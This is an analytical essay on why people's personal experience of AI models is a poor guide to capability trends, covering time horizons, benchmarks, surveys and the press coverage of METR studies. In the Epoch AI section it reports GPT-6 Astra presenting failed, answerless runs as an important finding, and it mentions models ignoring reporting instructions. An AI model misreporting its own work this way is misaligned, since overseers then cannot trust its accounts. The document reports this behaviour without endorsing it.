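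Users can separate a model's improvement from their own by giving an older model their new instructions, since AI companies often keep older models available to programmers for a while. Suppose last year's model did 30 percent of a person's tasks acceptably last year, and this year's model does 70 percent. If the old model now manages 45 percent with the better instructions, then 15 points of the 40-point gain came from the user. METR's pilot, which randomly assigned participants to one of two generations of Claude, works on the same principle.

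### Growth that multiplies

Even a user who remembers last year accurately has to judge what the change implies for next year, and people are bad at this when growth is exponential. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend exponentially growing series, shown as numbers or graphs, by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. The faster the series grew, the worse they did. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

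*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* describes the pattern with a simple model. If the series really grows by a factor of e^*b* at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

*α* × e^(*βb*)

where *α* is 1 or a little more and *β* is typically below 0.2. In other words, people use less than a fifth of the true exponent. As the paper's title says, showing them more of the series did not help, so ten years of using a technology may not teach anyone to project it.

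If people misjudge the time horizon in the same way, growth by a factor of 10 per year would feel like growth by a factor of at most about 1.6. A person who learned that models can now do a working week's worth of work would expect them to do about a week and a half's worth by late 2027, when the current trend implies ten weeks. The trend may not hold, and the experiments used series on paper, which AI users rarely see. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* also found that people extrapolated falling series much better than rising ones, though even then only about a quarter of participants given numbers got the answer right. The five-minute row of the first table contains a falling series, since the failure rate halves each time the horizon doubles.

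People who understand the mathematics can still choose the wrong rate. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend, a little less than two doublings a year, implied just under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth had perhaps sped up, and put the chance of exceeding 40 hours at one in five. Within two months Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by March the forecast looked much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a new guess of over 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week lies between the two forecasts, although METR used a different set of tasks and the year had six weeks left.

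An exponential curve can also mislead people who trust it too much, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages. METR says it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that if it fitted a curve that levels off, small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. So nobody can tell from the chart or from experience when the doubling will stop.

### The trend depends on the measure

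Every row of the table of horizons shows the same progress, but the trend looks different from row to row. In the top row, success on one-hour tasks rises by 17 points, then 13, 9 and 5, so AI progress seems to be levelling off. Success on day-long tasks rises by 9, 13, 17 and 17 points, so progress seems to be speeding up. The horizon itself grows by 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, which looks explosive, but its logarithm rises in a straight line.

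None of these is the real shape of progress in general capability, because general capability has no natural scale. Temperature has one, so we can say that a room warmed as much this hour as last. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on an exam probably knows more mathematics than one who gets 4, but it doesn't make sense to say that the first is 50 percent better at mathematics. Benchmark scores mostly work like exam marks. They rank models, but the sizes of the gaps depend on which questions the benchmark contains.

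Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The assumed curve determines how much ability a given rise in score represents. Models' scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line, while their time horizons have risen more and more steeply, and people use both to judge how fast AI is improving.

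Measuring AI progress by the hours added to its time horizon gives odd results. Opus 4.6's horizon was about seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's, which was only about five hours. By that measure, AI improved more in the ten weeks between them than in its entire previous history. But those ten weeks brought only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, whose horizon in 2019 was about two seconds, and Opus 4.5. Doublings aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

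The choice of tasks also changes the slope. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with OpenAI's measurements of its own internal work, where horizons were far shorter and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

Trends are still meaningful, since models can be ranked and some measures have units that people care about, such as the hours an agent saves or the share of a firm's invoices it processes correctly. But a user who says AI progress is slowing down and another who says it is speeding up may both be right, because their claims conflict only if they use the same measure.

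### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Patel's two forecasts, made 17 months apart, show that we can infer little about the trend from the level of today's tools. In his June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he rejected the idea that stodgy managers were the reason large companies weren't using language models to transform their work. He thought it was hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models because they lacked some fundamental abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job. He based this on the hundred hours he had spent building tools for the podcast.

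By that December the argument had become more general. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes companies paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn such skills by themselves on the job, and that if they wouldn't, human-level AI was not imminent. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months.

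His opinion of the tools has barely changed. In 2025 he took their inability to learn on the job as a sign that progress would be slow until somebody fixed it, but now he thinks AI research done by AI will fix it.

In his reply to critics, Patel compares GPT-6 with GPT-3, a model from 2020. He calls both narrow but says GPT-6 does basically everything far better, and he expects AI researchers to make that much progress in a single year.

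Besides AI's results in mathematics, he credits three months of debating the question with other people, and he cites figures from inside the companies. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

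Patel's change of mind doesn't show that the new forecast is right. Cindy Wu objects that most of the work in AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, which is the kind of task that is hard to check. Patel replies that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Trying the tools on a podcast won't settle this disagreement.

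### When people say a model has got worse

Users sometimes report the opposite trend, complaining that a model has become lazier or more stupid. Some of these complaints have turned out to be true, though they appear so regularly that it is easy to dismiss them all.

In August 2025, many Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. The following month, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Another sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, affecting 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted, and their later requests were likely to go to the wrong servers too. Some users therefore got much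 worse answers while others saw nothing wrong, and both groups described their experience accurately. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic published a second account in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. A separate fault kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to write less had made its code worse. The underlying model had not changed, so users were right that the product had declined but wrong if they concluded that the model had. The faulty router on the day GPT-5 came out is a similar case.

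Other complaints are less well supported. In July 2023, when users said GPT-4 had become worse, an OpenAI vice-president denied it and suggested that people who use a model more heavily start to notice problems they hadn't seen before. That same month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98 percent in March to 2 percent in June. But every number in the test was prime, so a model that had switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no would have produced the same collapse. When the researchers added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The June version also wrapped its programs in formatting marks that the test could not run, which made its code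 look much worse than it was. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and that was a nuisance for some users, but the study gave little evidence that it had lost an ability.

Chance alone would produce a steady supply of complaints even if a model never changed. Suppose it fails on 10 percent of requests, and a million people each send it 20 requests a day. Each day, about 11,000 of them will see six or more failures, at least three times the average of two. If a few hundred of them posted about it, the posts would look like a wave of complaints.

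A user who suspects a decline can start with the symptoms. Foreign characters in an English answer point to a fault, while a feeling that the answers have become blander could come from almost anything. It also helps to check whether people who hadn't read each other's posts began complaining on the same date. The best test is to send the same requests, with clear right answers, on different dates to both the app and a fixed version of the same model that programmers can call directly. If only the app has got worse, the product is at fault. Reliably telling a success rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent takes about 200 attempts at each date.

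Even a confirmed decline in one product is weak evidence about the trend in AI. The faults of August 2025 were real, and anyone who extrapolated from them would have expected further decline, but Anthropic released Opus 4.5 less than three months later.

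## How well impressions agree with benchmarks and with real work

Each of the four premises can fail, but the errors could still be small or cancel out. One way to find out is to compare people's impressions of AI directly with measurements. Where the two disagree, the measurement could be wrong, because a model can score higher on a benchmark without becoming more useful to anybody.

### Votes on unnamed models

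LMArena is a website where a person types a request, gets answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better answer. Voters don't know which model is newer or more expensive, so reputation can't sway them. The site turns the votes into ratings. If one model has rating *a* and another has rating *b*, the share of votes that the first should win is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

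A lead of 50 points means winning about 57 percent of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64 percent, so people often prefer the lower-rated model's answer. Someone with the average voter's taste who compares ten pairs of answers from two models 50 points apart has a 22 percent chance of preferring the lower-rated model in most of the pairs. That person would need nearly 400 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting the lead. Few chatbot users make ten, and their comparisons are neither blind nor side by side.

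Many people's combined ratings are much steadier than any one person's, and they can agree closely with benchmarks. Rankings from MixEval, a 2024 benchmark, had a correlation of 0.96 with LMArena's, which are based on users' votes. But MixEval uses questions picked to resemble what people ask online, and the models compared ranged from weak to strong, so almost any test would have put them in a similar order.

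Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the agents of late 2026. The closest thing is a comparison of a single pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, by Improvado, a marketing software company. The two tied at 53 on one independent index of benchmarks. LMArena's ranking of agents put Fable first, but with overlapping margins of error, and Epoch AI's index put Astra first. One pair can't show a correlation, but the two models were close in both the votes and the benchmarks.

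The overall scores also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Epoch AI's index by 166 to 164. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A mathematician and a programmer could therefore prefer different models, and both preferences would agree with the benchmarks for their fields.

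Rankings based on votes can also mislead people who are choosing a model. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which it had tuned for conversation, on LMArena, where it ranked second. The released version later ranked 32nd. The voters had reported their preferences honestly, but anyone who chose Maverick because of its initial ranking got a different version from the one the voters had rated.

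### Older and newer models side by side

Most votes on LMArena are between models that are available at about the same time. To find out whether people notice progress, researchers have to show them an older and a newer model without saying which is which.

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human professional's on the same task, without knowing who produced which. The share of the models' work that graders rated at least as good as the human's more than doubled between GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, and GPT-5, released in summer 2025. So experts who judged finished work on fixed tasks saw a large improvement over those 15 months, while many chatbot users complained of a plateau.

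METR's pilot, which randomly gave people Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, also shows a large difference, but it measured how fast people worked, not how much better they thought the newer model was. No published experiment seems to have measured this in ordinary users. Such an experiment would have to give people last year's model and this year's under neutral names, let them use each for a few weeks on their normal work, and ask how much better one was than the other. The answers would show how much progress people notice when they don't have to rely on a year-old memory.

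### What the public and Anthropic's staff believe

If contact with frontier models changes what people think AI can do, an AI company's employees should disagree with the general public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that asked both groups mostly the same questions in August 2026. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults online, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. For each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, respondents gave the date by which they thought AI could match a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it for that.

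The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. They disagreed about 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of what they do at work now | 5% | Over half |
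| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second row covers only US adults with jobs, and the last only those who use AI at work.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the researchers think the groups differ in how they experience AI's capabilities, not in their theories of the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This interpretation is plausible, and the last row of the table fits it. But people who already expected a lot from AI were also more likely to join Anthropic, and its staff can see internal results and plans that the public can't. The survey can't separate these causes.

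The agreement about the present is some evidence that personal impressions are accurate, but it is weaker than it seems. On each question, 12 to 21 percent of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left these answers out, so the public's figures cover only people who had an opinion. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Nobody checked the answers against measured performance, so both groups could be wrong in the same way. Most Americans have never asked a chatbot for a scientific discovery, so on the harder tasks they were probably repeating what they had heard.

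Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people are better at judging a level than a trend. Staff watch new models replace old ones, often months before the public does, while many other people have mainly seen the product they use. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, most answers barely changed. The largest change was a rise from 39 to 44 percent in the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

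Surveys that relate people's own use of AI to their beliefs are less informative so far. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the Claude users who reported the largest speed gains were more worried about AI displacing workers. Their gains may have convinced them that AI is powerful, but they may equally have jobs that are well suited to AI, and so more reason to worry. Since April 2026, Anthropic (2026) has also run a survey to find out whether people's use of AI shapes their expectations. No study seems to have measured both how much people use AI and how accurate their beliefs about its abilities are.

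### A founder who saw no progress

In March 2025, the founder of a start-up that used AI to find security holes in software complained on the forum LessWrong that benchmark scores had been rising for months but the company's product had hardly benefited.

The founder had better evidence than most users because the company had worked on one problem since June 2024, had an internal benchmark, and tried almost every major new model. When it replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that first summer, scores on the benchmark rose sharply towards the maximum. The next two versions of Claude brought one minor improvement and one even smaller one. OpenAI's new reasoning models improved neither the benchmark scores nor the number of bugs that the developers found. Founders of other AI start-ups, working on unrelated products, also reported impressive announcements followed by mediocre results.

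The founder suggested that AI companies might be cheating by training models on the benchmarks' published answers, but doubted that this was the whole explanation. Most benchmarks also seemed to consist of exam-like puzzles that fit on a page, whereas the product had to navigate a large code base and work out what its security depended on. And models seemed to have learned to sound clever in conversation. They kept reporting harmless flaws even when told to report only those that an attacker could exploit in a live product.

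Several of the replies defended the benchmarks. Someone who ran evaluations at OpenAI called the progress "narrow", because the gains in mathematics and tightly specified programming were overwhelming but the evidence for broader tasks was weaker. Another commenter noted that the search company Kagi ranked models much as the public benchmarks did, even though it keeps its test questions largely private. If the public scores had come mainly from memorised answers, Kagi's ranking should have looked different.

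Other replies suggested that the problem was in the company's own test. Reasoning models worked best with different surrounding software from other models, so a product built around Claude might not have brought out what they could do. If benchmark scores were already near the maximum after the first upgrade, a second could raise them only slightly, although that wouldn't explain why the developers weren't finding more bugs. One commenter noted that the work would take a professional much longer than an hour, which was about the longest task the best models could then manage.

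People's experiences also conflicted. Someone else building a security tool had seen the same thing, but an employee of a market research firm wrote that, over about the same six months, AI had gone from the subject of a one-hour staff training session to something that could automate about half of the firm's work.

Some months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a reader asked whether the founder's experience had changed. The founder replied that it was "Completely different" and called the security holes that the company was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models "crazy". In the spring of 2026, another commenter reported a sudden rush of AI-assisted discoveries of flaws in cryptocurrency software.

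The founder was probably right about how well AI could do that job in early 2025, and about how little it had improved over the previous half year. But the same experience was a very poor guide to the next year. The founder had written that personal experience with the AI code editor Cursor and progress on long-running tasks would decide any forecast. In this case, someone with a fixed task and a record of results would have done better to give benchmarks some weight too, because they were showing improvements that reached the product later.

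### Passing the test and doing the job

Still, a good deal of evidence supported the founder's suspicion of benchmarks. The clearest comes from a 2026 METR check of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs that counts a repair as correct if the program then passes its tests. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 repairs written by AI agents. After allowing for inconsistency in their own decisions, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that had passed the tests.

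The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again, so the result doesn't mean that agents couldn't have produced acceptable code. However, a programmer who said in 2025 that agents' code passed the tests but needed rework was describing a problem that the benchmark missed. METR also found weaker evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate had risen more slowly than the benchmark score. If that is right, the benchmark overstated how fast agents were improving as well as how good they were.

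Scores can also rise because a benchmark has leaked into the training data. Once its questions and answers are online, they can end up in the text that companies use to train models, and a model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. Benchmark makers sometimes put a unique string in their files so that developers can filter them out, but people also quote individual questions in papers and blog posts without the string. In the LessWrong discussion, a Google DeepMind employee who had investigated one suspected leak described several safeguards against contamination but thought some benchmarks might be affected anyway.

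The employee was confident that any contamination at Google DeepMind was unintentional, but said that the company does work to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks. Some of the models, including Google's, were probably fitted too closely to these benchmarks, especially to LMArena's votes. This can happen without any answers leaking. If a company keeps choosing the version of a model that does best on a particular test, the score will gradually become a worse predictor of performance on other tasks.

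Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a batch of eight benchmarks reviewed by October 2026, Epoch AI graded one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four. A flawed benchmark can overstate ability, but it can just as easily understate it, for example by marking correct answers wrong.

A benchmark can avoid many of these problems by using paid work and human judges. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. The projects include architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and people judge whether each AI result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5 percent). Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable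 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8 percent) about eight months later. Part of the gain came from better software around the models.

A freelance designer who tried Fable 5 on six projects would probably have seen it fail on five. That would have given the designer a fair impression of its ability on this kind of work, and a fair reason to keep doing the work by hand. But Fable 5 had completed six times as many projects as the best agent at the start, and the designer could only have known this by keeping last year's attempts.

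### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best available agents to do Ho's own job, and they failed every task. Ho wanted to pick real tasks that people do regularly, judge how well AI does them, and repeat the test to see how quickly it improves. Ho accepted that the judgements would be subjective, but saw room for much more of this work because benchmarks kept running into the same limits.

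Epoch AI then turned the idea into a larger test of 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders scored the work against a written list of what they would expect from an employee, and 100 percent meant that it would be fine to leave the task to the AI. In October, the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back any work that scored at that level if a person had submitted it.

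A quick look could miss one of GPT-6 Astra's failures. In a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output length too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what those models could do, which might well have impressed someone who read only the summary. Fable 5.1's mistakes were easier to see. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, it designed a graph so crowded that it communicated very little.

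In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the newest models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but on Epoch AI's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

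So the benchmark index missed a difference that people who used both models for this kind of work would probably have noticed. They shouldn't infer too much from that difference, because eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and other tests of real work rank the models differently. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and tested models on 206 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. The problem with premise 2 applies here too, because "real work", like "AI ability", is not a single thing.

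Epoch AI also removed one task from its test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, and the team now partly automates that step. The removal was practical, but a test that drops each task as soon as models master it will show less progress than there has been, just as a programmer who keeps assigning harder jobs sees a steady failure rate even as the AI improves.

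A week before the November results, Mollick (2026) assessed the same Claude model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on using it before its launch. Mollick thought Fable 5.2 "almost" met the standard of artificial general intelligence, defined for the purpose as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The first example was a video that Fable had made from a single request for something impressive, which Mollick judged to be about as good as a human expert's work.

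This verdict and Epoch AI's differ less than they seem to. Mollick also found important areas where the model fell well behind people, and remarked that these gaps were harder to describe now that they were no longer simple errors. Much of the difference comes from what the model was asked to do. Mollick asked for anything impressive, so the model could choose something it was good at, whereas Epoch AI asked for a particular piece of work and already knew what a good one looked like. Users who mostly explore what a new model can do will tend to see what Mollick saw, and users who need a specific piece of work will have an experience closer to Epoch AI's.

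### A widening gap or a delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform the economy, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. On this view, a lawyer or manager who sees little progress may be right, and the benchmark charts mostly measure a different kind of task.

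Epoch AI's results fit this, since the models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement or picking up a style from examples. The way companies train models fits it too, because they can only score practice tasks automatically if the answers can be checked. If the gap keeps growing, rising benchmark scores will become a worse guide every year to how well AI does most people's jobs.

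The opposing view is that gains in useful work follow gains on benchmarks after a delay. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of digital work, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expected progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but warned that the tasks were too neat and self-contained for a high score to mean AI could take over a whole profession. The security start-up fits this pattern of delay. The gains its founder couldn't find in early 2025 appeared within about a year, by which time the models had also improved a great deal.

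A growing gap between success on benchmark tasks and on open-ended work doesn't settle the argument, because a fixed delay can also produce one. The figures below are invented, with both success rates following the same S-shaped curve and open-ended work exactly two years behind.

| Year | Benchmark tasks | Open-ended work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
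| 3 | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| 4 | 100% | 90% | 10 |

In years 1 and 2, people doing open-ended work would see benchmark scores rise rapidly while their own results barely changed, so they would have good reason to describe a gap between the two. Two years later, that gap would have nearly closed. Their observations up to year 2 would fit both a permanent gap and a delay.

Checking whether old gaps between benchmarks and real work have closed can help decide between the two views. Some have closed. Epoch AI now leaves basic charts partly to AI, and agents have gone from failing almost all of the freelance projects to completing about one in six. Others have hardly narrowed, such as the gap in learning a client's preferences over months. Both views may be right about different tasks, so benchmarks would predict progress on some kinds of work but not others. Measuring the delay for each task would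 help, but few tests of open-ended work have run long enough to do that.

### Experience that counts as evidence

Ho's test and a casual user's opinion both rest on one person trying AI on their own work and judging the results. Ho's is better evidence because the tasks were real, were chosen in advance, and can be run again. People playing with a new model tend to try tasks that they think will be fun or that they expect it to fail.

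Repeating a test shows how capability has changed only if the tasks stay the same. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes how a journalist built an agent to write their usual section of the newsletter. Six months later, the journalist gave Fable 5 the editor's job, which is bigger. That is a natural next test, and it shows how far the newer model can go, but its result can't be compared directly with the first. To measure the change, the journalist would also have to give the new model the old assignment.

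People's standards rise as they get used to better tools, so a lease summary that seemed excellent in January may seem ordinary in December. Writing down the requirements before seeing any results, such as the correct rent, the break clause and no invented terms, keeps the standard the same. It also makes readers look for mistakes they would otherwise miss in a fluent answer.

Grading is the laborious part, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to leave it to the AI. The person grading should also not know which model produced which answer, because expectations about the newest model are hard to put aside. A friend can shuffle the files in a minute to hide this.

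A lettings agent could compare last year's model with this year's in an afternoon by giving both the same twenty real jobs, saved from past work and including some long leases and a few awkward disputes. Using the same jobs makes the comparison more sensitive than it looks, because only the jobs where the two models' results differ matter. Suppose the new model succeeds on seven jobs that the old one failed, and fails none that the old one managed. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a split that one-sided only about once in 128 times. Twenty unconnected impressions of each model, formed months apart, would be far less sensitive.

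The security founder did nearly all of this and still got the next year wrong, partly because of how the test was set up. The surrounding software suited one company's models, so a rival's new abilities may not have shown. Trying each new model with instructions and tools that suit it would have helped, though that takes time a small company may not have. Scores on the internal benchmark were also close to the maximum after the first upgrade. A set of twenty jobs can't show that next year's model is better if today's already does them all well, so several should be jobs no current model can do.

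## What evaluators should tell the public

Few people will save twenty tasks from work and try them on every new model. Most will keep judging AI by their own use and by news of evaluators' measurements, so reporting those measurements well could correct many of the errors that come from personal use. METR's two trials with software developers show how easily the reporting goes wrong.

### METR's results in the news

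In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues stated the limits of this result clearly. They put "Early-2025 AI" in the paper's title, wrote that many causes of the slowdown were specific to the setting they studied, and said the results did not imply that AI was useless in other realistic settings.

A year later, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) presented the finding to Chinese readers as news. The headline, which means "Writing code with AI makes developers 19% less efficient", gives no date and doesn't identify which developers. By then METR had been saying for five months that developers were probably gaining more from AI than in the trial. The summary gives Cursor Pro and Claude as examples of the tools, and a reader in July 2026 would naturally have thought of the current versions. The headline's figure is also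 wrong, because someone who takes 19 percent longer gets 16 percent less done in an hour.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, was more careful. Fortune's headline made clear that this was one experiment, and the article included the researchers' warnings that the sample was small and that better tools might come. But Fortune first published the story in July 2025 and republished it with a January 2026 date, noting this at the very end. Coding agents had become dependable in between. Rogelberg also wrote that the developers had "an average of five years of experience", but that was their average time on those particular projects. This error hides a likely reason for the slowdown, which is that the developers had far more context about their own code than the AI had.

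Some people then misread METR's February 2026 update in the opposite direction. METR had reported time savings of 18 percent for ten returning developers and 4 percent for 47 new ones, and had called the data unreliable. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* describes people citing this as new research showing an 18 percent productivity boost, which was the figure for the smaller group. According to a summary of *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the overall estimate was a speedup of about 6 percent. But at least one blogger told readers that the update had left the 19 percent slowdown unchanged.

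METR made both mistakes easier. The update's title announces a change of experimental design but gives no finding. The text describes the time saved as "a speedup of -18%", which a hurried reader could mistake for a slowdown. The correction also spread more slowly than the original result. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls the 2025 result as being "all over the place" but says its writer came across the February update only later.

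METR (2025) explains that its researchers had expected people to overgeneralise the slowdown. They considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, which had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold for other tools and workflows. They decided that this would underplay a real, measured slowdown, especially one in tension with METR's own work on time horizons. Instead, they put as much context as they could into the title and subtitle of the main chart, because they thought many people would see nothing else.

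Burying the slowdown would have been worse, since an evaluator that plays down inconvenient results soon stops being useful. But journalists can easily leave out context that is in a subtitle. A TIME newsletter asked its readers, "Could coding with AI slow you down?", but METR had measured 16 people working on their own mature projects.

People have misread METR's chart of time horizons in similar ways. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told listeners that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, but the doubling was in the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart measures neither how many jobs AI can displace nor how likely an AI takeover is, though people have cited it as evidence about both. *The latest AI scaling graph* criticizes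 social media posts for applying a result about software to tasks in general, which METR's paper never did. METR wrote in 2025 that it wished its blog post had been clearer about this.

Specialists also simplify their explanations. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's score as based on the longest task the model can complete, then explains that the score actually comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures. Someone who read only the summary could think that a model with a five-hour horizon can be trusted with any four-hour task.

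### What a reader needs to know

For each premise of the argument from personal use, a public statement has to supply the relevant information. Otherwise, readers will rely on their own experience.

People who read "AI" in a headline think of the AI they use. Evaluators should therefore state which model and version they tested, what software it ran with, who has access to it, and when they tested it. METR includes only public models on its time horizon page and warns readers that the page is not a complete record of the most capable ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for example, were missing from it in May 2026. The test date should be in the same sentence as the result, so that a headline writer doesn't drop it by accident. If time horizons grow about tenfold a year, as METR's latest figures imply, a year-old figure is about a tenth of the current one.

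To judge the premise about tasks, readers need to know what kind of work the evaluator tested, who chose it, and what they left out. One of the researchers behind METR's time horizon writes that benchmark makers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two (METR, 2026). Horizons also differ between fields. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and operating it were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for a model with a five-hour horizon on software, its horizon on such tasks would be between three and eight minutes.

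METR has since tested more of the work it used to leave out. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models in its November update to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the update's title that capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

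How the evaluator judged success matters as much as the score. People easily forget that a 50 percent time horizon is the length of task an AI completes only half the time, and METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Measuring a horizon at 99 percent would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty, and METR doesn't have that many. Evaluators should also say what type of evidence they used. METR describes benchmarks as easy to repeat but liable to overstate what AI does in practice, trials as well controlled but expensive, and surveys as cheap but dependent on questions that people find hard to answer.

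Readers can't see a trend without a comparison on the same measure. Evaluators should give the previous system's result on the same tasks, and say so if the tasks have changed. They should also avoid saying "twice as good", because AI capability has no natural scale, as Lewis (2026) also argues in *General capability*. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots along with time horizons, so that readers can check how well human working time tracks difficulty for AI. The plots would help journalists and researchers more than the general public. METR also sees little reason to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best, although "new record" is the kind of claim that makes headlines.

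Finally, people will compare what evaluators tell them with what they have seen. A developer who had spent a month on AI-assisted coding wrote that Becker and colleagues' finding "directly contradicts my experience", then described how the trial's setting differed. Most people won't make that effort. If evaluators explain in advance who will notice a change and who won't, a reader who sees no change has less reason to decide that either the evaluators or their own experience must be wrong.

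### One score, rewritten

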